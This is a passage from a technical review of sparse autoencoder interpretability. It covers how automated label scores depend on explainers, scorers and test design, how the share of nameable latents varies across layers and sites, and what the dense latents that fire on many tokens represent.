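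The choice of explainer has a smaller effect. At a pass mark of 0.70, half of the 8B model's labels pass. If scores are spread evenly between the quartiles, about 59% of the 70B model's labels would pass, nine percentage points more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost no better than the 70B model, although the researchers had not tuned their prompts for it. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median score from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 examples gave no further gain. The choice of scorer mattered about as much as the choice of explainer. The same labels had a median score of 0.74 with the 70B model as scorer and 0.70 with the 8B model. A latent can therefore count as unlabeled because the scorer failed to apply a good label.

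More recent comparisons also find that the pipeline matters. *FADE* (2025) reports better labels from larger explainers and from more examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to pipeline choices. In one comparison, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini labeled each latent from the same ten top-activating sequences, and Gemini Flash scored both sets of labels. The paper also scored three rewordings of each label, which should get the same score as the original if only the meaning counts. Two groups could therefore publish different shares of labeled latents even if their dictionaries were the same.

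All of these explainers are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the plateau between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not extend to current models.

### Top examples or a range of examples

An explainer that sees only a latent's strongest activations tends to write a narrow, specific label. If it sees examples from the whole range of activations, its label covers more of what the latent does but may miss the pattern. The difference in scores is small on average but can be very large for individual latents. Paulo and colleagues got a median detection score of 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with examples spread evenly across the range.

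One of their latents responds strongly to the word "buffer". The explainer's label from top examples described things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.74 on detection. Its label from a wider sample also included cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For another latent, top examples led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while a wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. At a pass mark of 0.85, each sampling method would label only one of these two latents, but a pipeline that wrote both labels and kept the better one would label both.

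Scores also depend on which passages are used to test the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, close to Paulo and colleagues' results. Its labels were based on the passages that activated each feature most strongly, which were often in only one or a few languages. The test also included passages with weaker activations, and the labels didn't cover many of these. The same labels would probably have scored higher if the test had used only the strongest activations.

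### Random or similar negatives

The choice of non-activating passages can make a test of a label easy or hard. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, describes a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this latent, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Suppose a detection test of the broad label uses 100 activating passages and 100 random ones. Hardly any random passage contains "stop", so the scorer gets nearly every passage right and the label scores close to 1.0. If the random passages are replaced with 100 inactive ones that all contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", the scorer accepts all 200 passages and the label scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

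Paulo and colleagues and SAEBench both use random negatives, so their scores are a weak measure of whether a label is specific enough. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking negatives from latents with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to tell such latents apart. The problem should get worse in larger dictionaries, because their latents tend to be narrower and have closer neighbors.

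*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses a stricter standard, under which a unit should activate on all text that refers to the concept in its label and on no other text. Even GPT-4's most confident labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates.

### Latents that miss text matching their own examples

A label can also pass the usual tests even if the latent fires on only some of the text that the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such latents in a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. They gave 15 short passages that activated a latent, without any label, to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten similar passages. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

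Of the 2,061 latents analyzed, 1,347 had a SAEBench score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The SAEBench test uses 14 sequences, so a score of 0.9 allows only one mistake. But at most four of those sequences are included to show the latent firing, and their selection favors strong activations. The test is therefore unlikely to find a gap in what the latent responds to.

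When a new passage failed to activate its latent, the cause was rarely that it imitated the latent's real examples poorly. Human annotators compared passages with the real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latent as "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it.

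These gaps affect about 6% of the high-scoring latents. Counting only high scorers that fired on more than half of the new passages lowers the labeled share from 65% to 61% of the latents analyzed. Earlier filtering excluded far more latents. The team had drawn 10,000 and dropped almost 80% of them because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when their passages were shortened. The 1,347 high scorers are about 13% of the original 10,000, and the dropped latents might have scored better or worse.

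Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get wider, in all seven kinds they tested. But Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEBench scores generally rise with width. Both results make sense if wider dictionaries split broad concepts into narrow latents. A latent for algebra may be easy to label, but a latent for mathematics then sometimes doesn't activate on algebra, and its label doesn't include that exception.

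### Labels across languages and scripts

Explainers mostly work from English text, so a label may fail to describe what a latent does on text in other languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the script can change while the words and meaning stay the same.

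The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with rewordings that native speakers checked. For each sentence, it selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and a reworded Russian version. It kept those whose labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, described a topic or meaning, then tested whether they fired on the other versions. The study looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that fired only on earlier tokens counted as a miss.

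At the deepest of the four layers tested, latents missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. Labels by Claude Sonnet and by Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio between the two scripts, which suggests that the difference comes from the latents. All the latents selected had already fired on the English original, which exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian but doesn't affect the comparison between scripts.

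A miss can occur on a sentence that does not contain the latent's labeled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The labels described the latents' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. Where the concept was absent, the latent had still fired on the English and Russian versions of the sentence, so the label was missing part of what activates the latent even in those languages.

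This check was small, and its only annotator, the author, could see which layer and script each case came from. Sampling error alone gives the 58% a range of about 46% to 71%. Deciding whether a sentence is "partly" about "historical events" also takes judgment, as the 16-point gap between the two readings shows. The result is good evidence that labels can fit a latent's top examples and still be incomplete, but it doesn't show precisely how often this happens.

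### Scoring without a written label

In all the label tests, a low score could come from the latent, the explainer or the scorer. The intruder test by Paulo and Belrose removes the explainer because it uses no written label. The scorer only has to pick which of five passages does not belong.

Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two other tests, which Anthropic ran with Claude 3 Haiku. In the contrastive test, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers find latents that fire on one sentence and not the other, show Claude passages that activate one of these latents, and ask which sentence activated it. In the sort test, they show Claude the passages that most strongly activate each of two latents and ask which latent a new passage is more likely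 to activate. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

The contrastive test came from a problem the team often ran into. A latent that seemed to be about flowers, for instance, might fire on a description of one flower but not another. The sort test can compare latents with closely related meanings, which can make it much harder than telling a latent's examples from random text.

The Anthropic team used the tests to compare six kinds of dictionary. The newer kinds did better than the standard one, but the tests probably could not detect the small differences among the newer kinds. The team had chosen its measures partly because they improved when the dictionary's training loss fell. That was a reasonable way to weed out noisy measures, but it means the scores aren't independent evidence that lower loss makes latents easier to interpret.

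*CE-Bench* (2025) scores a latent by comparing its activations on pairs of stories that differ in one chosen attribute, without using a language model as the scorer. This avoids the quirks of a scoring model, but a latent can only score well if it responds to one of the attributes in the stories.

### Weak explainers or latents without names?

A low label score may only mean that the explainer wrote a poor label, and there is good evidence that this happens often. When Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low SAEBench scores, most looked interpretable, and the team attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test. In early trials, they added automatic labels to the prompt that asked for new passages, and the new passages became less likely to activate the latent. This was apparently because the labels were too general and left out information that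 the examples contained.

Explainers that read only the passages that activate a latent are also unlikely to find a label that describes its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent with a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activates it. When they increased its activation, the model produced words about reputation, and that effect is a good label for the latent. Across many latents, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output.

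Researchers are trying to improve the explainers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer using the latents' activations as feedback. It tests a label by having a language model write five texts that should activate the latent and five that should not, then comparing the activations. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has the explainer write labels in a structured language instead of free text.

The human labels are the main evidence that weak explainers are not the only cause of low scores. If they were, careful human labels should have clearly raised scores on both detection and simulation. Human labels scored higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B on simulation, at 0.36 compared with 0.29, but no better on detection. We would expect a tie on detection if some latents represent things for which people have no words, a possibility OpenAI raised for neurons in 2023, because people and models would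 fail on the same latents.

Testing the same latents with and without labels would help separate these explanations. If a scorer can recognize a latent's passages from examples but not from its label, the latent has a consistent pattern that the label describes poorly. If a much stronger explainer still can't put that pattern into words, the latent is a serious candidate for structure that has no human name. A latent that fails both kinds of test could be noise, a mixture of several patterns, or a pattern too subtle for the scorer.

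## Does the nameable share vary with depth and place in the network?

The nameable share varies between layers, but studies differ on which layers have the most nameable features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found clear patterns in more latents from the first half of a small model's attention layers than from the second half. Paulo and colleagues got their lowest label scores in the earliest layers of a larger model, and roughly constant scores after that. These results come from different models, tests and places in the network, so they don't directly contradict each other.

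### What each activation contains

Researchers train dictionaries at three main sites: the attention output $a_j$ of a layer $j$, its MLP output $m_j$, and the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the token's initial list of numbers, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j)$$

A dictionary for the residual stream at a given layer has to represent content from every layer up to that point, while a dictionary for one attention layer's output only has to represent what that layer has gathered from the text so far.

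Studies differ in which list of numbers they call "attention output". An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and a linear map turns their joined outputs into the layer's contribution to the stream. Kissane and colleagues train on the joined outputs before this map, as do Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) in *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains after the map. Kissane and colleagues expect the same latents either way. But the map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a small reconstruction error before the map could become a large one after it.

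### Human ratings of attention latents

Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary on the attention output of each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Two of them rated 30 random live latents per dictionary between them. For each latent, they saw the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, random passages from lower activation ranges, the latent's approximate effect on the next token, and the earlier tokens that contributed most to it. They set a fairly high standard, counting a latent as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top passages and throughout the random ones.

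| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

The average is 80%, well above the shares in most of the human studies of other sites. The figures for single layers are imprecise because each is based on only 30 latents. For layer 8, the 95% interval runs from 41% to 77%. Pooling the layers gives clearer figures of 89% for layers 0 to 5 and 71% for layers 6 to 11, a difference of 18 points, plus or minus about 8.

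Differences in L0 and dictionary width probably don't explain this drop. Layers 0 and 11 have unusually low L0, so it makes sense to leave them out. L0 is similar in the remaining layers, at 15 to 20 in layers 1 to 5 and 16 to 21 in layers 6 to 10, and each of these groups contains one of the two dictionaries that are twice as wide as the rest. The share still falls from about 87% to 73%.

The ratings exclude latents that did not activate at least once in 100,000 inputs. If the number of such latents varies by layer, the dictionary share could follow a different trend.

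### Automated label scores

Paulo and colleagues scored labels for about 300 latents per layer from Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. L0 varied from 30 to 66 across layers, but this variation can't be the main reason the earliest layers scored low, because layers 0 to 2 have an L0 of 30 to 36 and layers 16 to 23 score higher with an L0 of 32 to 35.

The same researchers found slightly better labels for the residual stream than for MLP outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.83 for residual latents and 0.79 for MLP ones. Dictionary width can make as much difference. In Gemma 2 9B, residual dictionaries with 131,000 latents had a median of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for those with 16,000.

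He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B for *Llama Scope*. They had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23 on a scale from 1 to 5, and checked some of them by hand. About 10% had no discernible pattern, but this figure combines all three layers, so it doesn't show whether the share varies with depth. The test was also lenient, because GPT-4o saw only the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, and the other 90% include latents with a "broad consistent theme" but no clear structure.

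*Jumping Ahead* has 405 human ratings, spread over three sites in each of layers 9, 20 and 31. Each combination of layer and site therefore has only 45 ratings, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The newer dictionaries from He, Wang and colleagues, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, have no label scores.

*CE-Bench* tested six layers of Gemma 2 2B and found the highest scores in the middle of the network, at layers 10 and 15. But these scores aren't evidence about the share that people can name, because each dictionary is scored only by its most responsive latents. A layer could come first with a few excellent latents and thousands of poor ones.

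### Token patterns, abstract content and output

A common explanation for depth trends is that early layers detect particular tokens, middle layers represent more abstract content, and late layers prepare the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) predicts that highly abstract features will be found in the middle layers. It cites an experiment in which changing the residual stream in those layers reversed the sentiment of the model's output more effectively than changing it in other layers.

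Kissane and colleagues found a similar progression when they inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Layers 0 to 3 mostly had latents for single tokens, pairs of tokens and other syntax. Layers 4 to 9 had increasingly complex ones, such as those for phrases about reasoning or for relationships in time. The latents in the last layer were mostly syntactic again.

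Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured part of this progression. They took the passages that most strongly activate a latent and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

In trained Pythia models, the entropy of the tokens a latent fires on rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In copies of the models with random weights, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, which suggests that the trend comes from training. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, since a latent that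 fires on unrelated tokens would also have it.

Label scores for the larger trained and random models were similar. A layer full of single-token latents can therefore score as high as a layer of abstract ones, so label scores alone are not a reliable way to compare layers.

The progression would explain why Kissane and colleagues could name fewer latents in the middle layers than in the early ones, though they also say that raters might miss abstract patterns. It doesn't fit the last layer so well. If latents there are mostly syntactic, they should be easy to name, but the share was only 63%. The sample was 30 latents, which gives an interval of about 44% to 80%, so the true share could rise more after the middle layers than this figure shows. The progression also doesn't explain the low scores in Gemma's earliest layers. Those may be partly because latents for common tokens, like the one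 for linking verbs, do badly in detection tests.

Late latents may also be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues had a language model label latents from the next tokens they made more likely, then tested whether the labels fit text that the model wrote with the latent turned up. The labels scored higher in later layers. Being close to the output probably helps but isn't enough, because random directions had no describable effect even in late layers. A late layer's nameable share could therefore be higher when labels describe outputs than when they describe inputs.

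### Reconstruction quality by layer and site

How well people can label a layer's latents is separate from how well the dictionary reconstructs its activations. In the GPT-2 ratings, the dictionary for layer 11 recovers more of the loss than the one for layer 1 (89% compared with 78%), but a much smaller share of its latents are interpretable (63% compared with 87%). Across all 12 layers, the two measures have a correlation of 0.58, but this falls to 0.17 without layer 0, which is the best or joint best on both, and layer 8, which is the worst on both.

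He, Wang and colleagues measured reconstruction of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In the 1.7B model, they compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents with target L0 of 80 and 160. Replacing attention outputs with reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than replacing MLP outputs or the residual stream. Reconstructions of MLP outputs and the residual stream worked well in layers 0 and 1, clearly worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better from layer 5 on. The researchers suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily.

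Ranking the sites by variance explained gives a different order than ranking them by how much their reconstructions damage the model's predictions. In the 4B model, variance explained was high for attention outputs and the residual stream, and notably lower for MLP outputs in the middle layers, but MLP reconstructions damaged predictions less than attention reconstructions did.

Results from the other sets of dictionaries differ on which site's reconstruction raises the loss most. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual stream reconstructions consistently raised Gemma 2's loss the most, although the fraction of variance unexplained was similar across sites. Their explanation is that one attention or MLP output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it changes the stream only slightly. He, Shu and colleagues found that residual dictionaries generally did best in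 Llama 3.1 8B, on both loss and variance explained.

The explanation for Gemma should apply to Qwen3 too, so it is surprising that attention reconstructions hurt Qwen3's performance so much. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on interactions with context, but that should also be true in Gemma. The difference could come from the models, from whether the dictionaries were trained on activations before or after the linear map, or from how well each team trained them. I don't think the published results show which.

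Two of the usual measures also make comparisons between sites misleading. One is loss recovered, which Kissane and colleagues warn about because setting the whole residual stream to zero is much more destructive than removing one attention output. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0. Zeroing the residual stream raises it to 11.0 and a reconstruction raises it to 3.4, so loss recovered is 95%. Zeroing one attention output raises the loss to 3.2 and a reconstruction raises it to 3.05, so loss recovered is 75%. The residual stream reconstruction scores higher even though it increases the loss eight times as much.

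Variance explained has a similar problem in *Llama Scope*, which compares the error with the activation's squared length instead of its variance around the average. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 9, the variance around it is 1, and the squared error is 0.5. The *Llama Scope* formula gives 95%, while the usual one gives 50%. The *Llama Scope* formula therefore inflates the score at sites with a large average activation.

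### Which comparisons are fair?

Activation size can also affect how many latents are active. Lieberum and colleagues report that the typical length of activations varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Activations that are ten times as long produce squared errors a hundred times as large, so the same sparsity penalty will allow many more active latents. *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* both rescale activations before training to avoid such problems.

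| Comparison of layers | Same width? | Same L0? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | Except in two layers | No, 3 to 21 | Human ratings, loss |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Yes | No, 30 to 66 | Label scores |
| Heap and colleagues, Pythia | Yes | Yes, 32 | Label scores, entropy, reconstruction |
| He, Shu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes, about 50 | Reconstruction |
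| He, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 | Yes | Same target | Reconstruction |

Comparing sites at the same L0 can still be unfair, though. The residual stream may well contain more concepts at once than a single attention output, so an L0 of 50 could be more than enough for the attention output but too low for the residual stream. Wider dictionaries don't always help either. In Qwen3-1.7B, the larger attention dictionaries recovered the model's performance less reliably than the smaller ones at the same L0. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes much of the variance in label scores to the pipeline, so scores from different studies are even harder to compare.

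### From one layer to the whole model

Some of the best-known dictionaries cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4 cover a layer about five sixths of the way through. A nameable share measured with such a dictionary applies only to that layer. Judging by GPT-2 Small, the share could easily differ by 10 or 20 percentage points at other layers.

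Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ScopeSAE* that no single layer can account for a model's predictions, because the most relevant layer differs from token to token. Their method estimates how much each layer's activation contributes to predicting the next token, picks the layer with the highest estimate, and trains one dictionary on the activations it picks. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 64 active latents, inserting these reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the intact model, while a standard single-layer dictionary raised it by 0.10. But the method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which may leak information about the answer, so the improvement is weak evidence that the reconstructions are better than the original activations.

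Knowing the nameable share at every layer wouldn't give the share for the whole model. Suppose people can name 80% of latents at each of 12 layers, and a behavior depends on one latent per layer. If the same concept passes through all 12 layers, and is either nameable everywhere or nowhere, people can name the whole chain 80% of the time. If each layer's latent is nameable independently of the others, they can name the whole chain only $0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$ of the time. Lieberum and colleagues say that matching latents across neighboring layers is an open problem, so it isn't clear where real models fall between these cases. Naming every latent in an attention output would also leave out how the layer determines which tokens it attends to, which Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries don't cover.

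## What are the latents that fire on a large share of tokens?

Most dictionaries contain a few dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Evidence suggests that they correspond to real directions in the model's activations. But researchers have explained fewer than half of them, and many of the explanations describe what a latent does rather than what text it responds to.

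### Why so few latents matter

An explainer labels a latent by identifying what its activating passages have in common. If a latent fires on a third of all tokens, those passages include almost every kind of text, so its label is usually vague. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that label scores fell as latents fired more often, at every level of sparsity they tried. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found the same in dictionaries for Gemma 3, although the drop was slight.

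*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of dense latents. It mainly uses dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Its figures imply that about 105 latents, only 0.6% of the dictionary, are dense at layer 25, the model's last layer. Together they account for more than ten of the active latents on an average token.

Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each latent's label score by how often the latent fires. With yes-or-no scores, this gives the active share, pooled over many tokens. Their extreme example is a dictionary in which a small group of latents reconstructs the activations completely, and each of the remaining latents detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens. The unweighted average label score would be excellent, even though nobody could label the latents that reconstruct the activations.

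### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They took a dictionary for layer 25 and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which contains every weighted sum of their directions. They set the part of each activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they trained another dictionary after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

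At both widths, the dictionary trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. This suggests that dense latents depend on what the activations contain, since otherwise the new dictionary should have learned its own. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, and their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

The individual latents are less stable than the subspace. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, found that dictionaries trained from different random starting points had dense latents in the same subspace, but not the same dense latents. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because dense latents are often active together, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations just as well from mixtures of the model's own directions as from the directions themselves.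 A person could fail to label one of these mixtures even if every underlying direction had a simple meaning.

The control matched the number of latents removed but not the variance they accounted for, and the dense subspace may well have held much more. If a dictionary could not break a high-variance part of the activations into sparse pieces, it might also cover that part with dense latents, and it would stop doing so once that part was removed. So the experiment ties dense latents to particular directions in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions. The steering and entropy experiments are better evidence that it does.

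### Two latents for one direction

In most dictionaries, a latent's activation can't be negative. If a model stores a quantity $v$ along a direction $d$, and $v$ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the dictionary needs two latents to represent it:

$$v\,d = \max(v,0)\,d + \max(-v,0)\,(-d)$$

When $v = -3$, the latent for $d$ is off and the latent for $-d$ has an activation of 3. Sun and colleagues call such latents antipodal pairs. They look for them by comparing each latent $i$ with every other latent $j$, using the cosine similarity between their encoder weights and between their decoder weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The antipodality score is the largest product of the two:

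$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\right)\cdot \cos\!\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\right)$$

If the similarities are −0.95 and −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked for such duplicates and found none. Most dense latents scored high, and most of those active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2 and in a second kind of dictionary.

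*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this result for the simplest case, a single number encoded by a dictionary. The best solution uses one latent if the number is usually zero and two opposite latents otherwise. This would also explain why dense latents tend to fire on no more than half of all tokens, since each one encodes only one sign.

The number of dense latents depends partly on how the dictionary is designed. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes dictionaries whose latents can be negative, so that one latent can represent both ends of an axis such as male and female. Replacing each pair of opposite latents with one signed latent would halve the number of paired latents and make each one fire about twice as often, without changing the model. The active share would barely change, because only one latent in a pair is active at a time.

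Transcoders may not have antipodal pairs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2025, Chen and Batson looked at the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, which represents the MLP blocks of all layers together, and found none. They point out that there is no reason to expect any, because a transcoder's latents describe what the blocks compute rather than what the residual stream contains. They had plausible labels for six of the ten, including commas, newlines and tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence. The transcoder had 30 million latents, enough to split the dense latents into many narrower ones. Because that hadn't happened, Chen and Batson suspect that the other four also have an interpretable role.

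### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues use automated tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. They describe the tests' cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | Test | Where it mainly appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from a text boundary | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole input throughout |
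| Context-binding | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in ten directions that barely affect token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
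| Principal-component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Usually one pair per layer |

For position latents, the researchers measured how far each activation extends along a latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and correlated this with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the input. The paragraph latents they examined didn't respond to extra newlines added only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks. However, the cutoff is a lenient rank correlation of 0.4, at which position accounts for only 16% of the variation in rank. "Tracks position" can therefore be a correct label for a latent and still leave out most of what it does.

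The test for meaningful-word latents uses about 200,000 tokens of text tagged by part of speech. Single categories such as verbs predicted the latents poorly. A category combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, an AUC of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens that activate a latent are meaningful words and 80% of the tokens that don't activate it are not.

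Alphabet latents affect the first letter of the next token. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most in one direction start with R. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, but only 21 were dense. Some of the others affect longer prefixes, such as "br", and fire on less than 1% of tokens.

The principal-component class has the least informative name. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and one antipodal pair of latents usually reconstructs most of it. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance, but Sun and colleagues found that most other dense latents have little to do with even the top five components. The first component also captures different things in different models. *Massive Activations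 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that it held about 97% of the variance in GPT-2, but only 4% when the first token of each text was left out. In Pythia-160M, leaving out the first token lowered its share only from 92% to 88%.

### Steering context-binding latents

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, whose subject varies by document. In one document, one latent of an antipodal pair at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Given examples from a single document, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote specific labels for the first latent, such as one about a particular series of books. Given examples from several documents, it wrote general labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

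Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents mark whichever idea is currently active in a text, much as a variable in a program can hold different values. To test this, they had Gemma 2 2B continue passages of at least 400 tokens. They removed the pair's subspace from the activations and added one latent's direction back, at twice the strength it had earlier in the passage. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the text that had activated the first latent or the second, or whether this was unclear.

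The researchers counted flips, the cases where steering changed the judgment. Roughly half of the flips would go the intended way if steering had no consistent effect, but for one pair at layer 13, 81.5% did. For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2 to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same document, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other documents.

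This is good evidence that the directions affect what the model writes, and that the effect depends on the document. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with a variable. The eleven pairs were the best performers, so their results probably overstate how well steering works for a typical pair. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that each latent represents one general property, too abstract to describe, that happens to match the casino in one text and healthcare in another.

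### Nullspace latents and entropy

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the stream barely change any of these scores, and researchers call them collectively a quasi-nullspace. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all latents had more than 0.2 of their encoder weight in these directions, but three quarters of that group were dense. Those dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents at the layer.

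These latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and the tokens they promote are mostly ones the model rarely saw in training. They can still affect the output indirectly, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing token scores. If a latent adds length in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream.

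Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 3 and the nullspace part has length 4. The two are perpendicular, so the total length is 5, and rescaling it to 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. If the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens is five times the length of the useful part, the gap is 3, and the leading token gets a probability of 95%. Without the nullspace part, the useful part would have length 1, the gap would be 5, and the probability would be 99.3%. The nullspace part therefore makes the model less confident by raising the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how widely probability is spread over tokens.

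Sun and colleagues tested whether this happens by removing the information along each nullspace latent's direction and measuring the change in the entropy of the model's predictions, with 50 random latents for comparison. Some nullspace latents had much larger effects than the random ones. Removing the direction of one pair lowered the entropy, and this effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed. This is as expected from the mechanism, since in the example the gap would stay at 3 if the model still divided by 5. The pair's activation was also strongly correlated with the entropy.

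Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. The researchers speculate that some of these track attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. So the nullspace test shows where a latent's direction lies, but its function has to be tested separately.

### How much do the six classes cover?

The number of dense latents rises sharply in some of layers 0 to 4, mostly because of latents for meaningful words that fire just often enough to count as dense. It is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and increases again in the last two layers. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the subspaces of the last few layers differ from both.

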